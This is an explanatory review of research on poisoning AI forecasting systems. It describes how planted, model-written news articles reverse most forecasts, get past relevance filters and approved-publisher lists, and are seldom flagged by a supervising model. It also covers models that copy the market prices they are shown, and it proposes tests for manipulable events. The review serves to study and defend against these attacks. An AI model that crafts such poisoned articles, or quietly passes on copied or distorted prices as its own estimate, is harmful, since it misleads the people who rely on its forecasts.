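Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, used 17.4 million news articles and 500 questions whose answers were already known. For each question, a language model wrote articles supporting one answer. Of the forecasts that had been below 50 percent, one article pushed 56 percent above that level and five pushed 74 percent above it, whereas five balanced articles on the same topics pushed 30 percent above it. The digital currency company Tether did not become insolvent in 2025, but five false reports raised one forecaster's estimate of the chance that it would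 from 15 to 95 percent.

The same planted articles moved forecasts by about 21 percentage points whether Lu and Zhang labelled them as coming from a major news agency or an obscure site. Filtering articles more strictly made the problem worse, because the planted ones were written to be relevant and passed the filter more often than real news.

These forecasters were small, weak models. Even without planted articles, the best of them did worse than answering every question with 15 percent, the share of events that happened. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets. When a model was shown one invented article that contradicted its forecast, it switched sides 82 percent of the time on share-price questions and 74 percent on prediction-market questions.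 When they reran the share-price forecasts without the article, 17 percent reversed.

An invented article changed the up-or-down decision in 64 percent of share forecasts. A genuine article in the same position, used as a control, changed it in 22 percent, so most of the effect came from the invented claim. Sports forecasts were reversed least often, at 51 percent, and political forecasts most often, at 88 percent.

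In practice, the system first has to find the article. On questions about shares, a forecaster that searched once found it in 17 percent of runs. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and one by the company xAI, from their published descriptions. In these systems, several agents search separately and the system then combines their forecasts. They found the article in about 90 percent of runs. On political questions, they then reversed 63 and 74 percent of the forecasts that had opposed the article, compared with 31 percent for the forecaster that searched once. Thorough searching makes such systems accurate, but it also makes them likely to find a false report.

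The collections held only a few thousand passages each, so a planted article had less competition than it would on the web. But Lu and Zhang's forecasters found 84 percent of the planted articles among 17.4 million real ones.

The models could not reliably tell false reports from real ones. When Zhang and Stadie showed them single passages and asked whether each was invented, they labeled 98 percent of the invented passages as invented, but also 46 percent of the genuine ones. A new event is missing from a model's training data, so real and false news look equally unfamiliar. In the AIA system, a supervising model flagged the story's weak sourcing in 29 percent of runs, but it could overrule the other agents only when highly confident, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs.

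### Why accuracy hides the damage

Zhang and Stadie found that the planted articles barely changed average accuracy on shares. If somebody with no special knowledge takes control of a forecaster that correctly predicts the direction of 55 shares in 100, its accuracy will fall to about 50 in 100. A user would need several hundred forecasts to notice the difference, and the manipulator would have controlled all of them.

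Planted news can improve a forecaster's score. About 85 percent of the events in Lu and Zhang's questions did not happen, and their basic forecaster was biased toward "yes." False articles supporting "no" cut its average squared error from 0.250 to 0.217, while those supporting "yes" raised it to 0.451.

Lu and Zhang tested a defence in which the forecaster made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. This reduced the effect of one planted article to the level of random variation, but five planted articles made up most of what the forecaster read and still flipped 52 percent of forecasts. A list of approved publishers worked until the researchers put an approved name on the false articles, so such a list needs a way to verify who published a story.

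Zhang and Stadie combined a filter for suspicious passages with separate forecasts from different parts of the archive. The combination withstood four planted articles but not sixteen. It also changed 29 percent of decisions when there was no attack, discarded 39 percent of the genuine news and needed 48 calls to a model instead of one. A system that searches the open web cannot divide the archive in this way because it does not control the index.

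### Copied prices

AI forecasters also read prediction markets. ForecastBench gives many of its entrants the current market price with each question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models copied the price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price.

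Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a model would get on the benchmark's index by copying the price it was shown. Higher scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, while the benchmark's own models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. Dominus warns that a forecast close to the price does not prove that the model copied it.

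Relying on market prices is usually sensible. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the price beat its system on heavily traded markets, and that the best mixture of the two gave the system's forecast about a third of the weight. But such a mixture passes on most of any distortion in the price. If someone pushes a price up by 15 points, the combined forecast rises by about 10, even if the AI's own estimate stays the same.

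In the experiment on Manifold, prices that researchers had deliberately moved seemed to recover faster when Metaculus offered traders an independent estimate. An AI forecast based on the market price is not independent, so traders who treat it as a second opinion will count the same distorted price twice. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says that no one has explored whether the top systems forecast independently. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer.

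No published experiment seems to have moved a market price and then recorded how AI forecasters respond. Such an experiment would be easy to run alongside the earlier one. Researchers would raise some prices at random, lower others, and ask the same AI systems for forecasts with and without access to the market. They could then divide the gap in forecasts between the raised and lowered markets by the gap in prices. The result would be 1 if the whole distortion carried over to the forecasts and 0 if it had no effect.

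### Events that somebody can arrange

There also seem to be no tests on questions whose answer a bettor could change. "Mention markets" would suit such tests because they take bets on whether a company's executives will use a particular word in a call with investors, and an executive can decide the outcome by saying it. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested AI forecasts on these markets and found that the forecasts improved when the model had relevant documents and the market price. It used records of past calls and did not examine feedback effects, such as how speakers respond to knowing about the bets.

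Researchers could test, without real bets, whether an AI system accounts for tampering. They could ask it for the chance that an airport thermometer will read 22°C on a cool evening, then ask again after adding that strangers have bet $1 million on the reading and that anyone can reach the sensor. A system that forecasts only the weather will give the same answer both times.

A fuller test would use real events that do no harm. Suppose 200 people are about to give talks, and each has used a certain word in 20 percent of their past talks. Researchers secretly offer half of them $50 to say it. An AI system that has read the old talks forecasts 20 percent for everyone. If the speakers without an offer behave as before, the system's average squared error on them is 0.16. If 95 percent of those with an offer say the word, the error on them is 0.61. The researchers could then tell the system that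 some speakers had been offered money, but not which ones, and measure how much its forecasts rose. If they also told it that half had been offered money, the best forecast for each speaker would be 57.5 percent.
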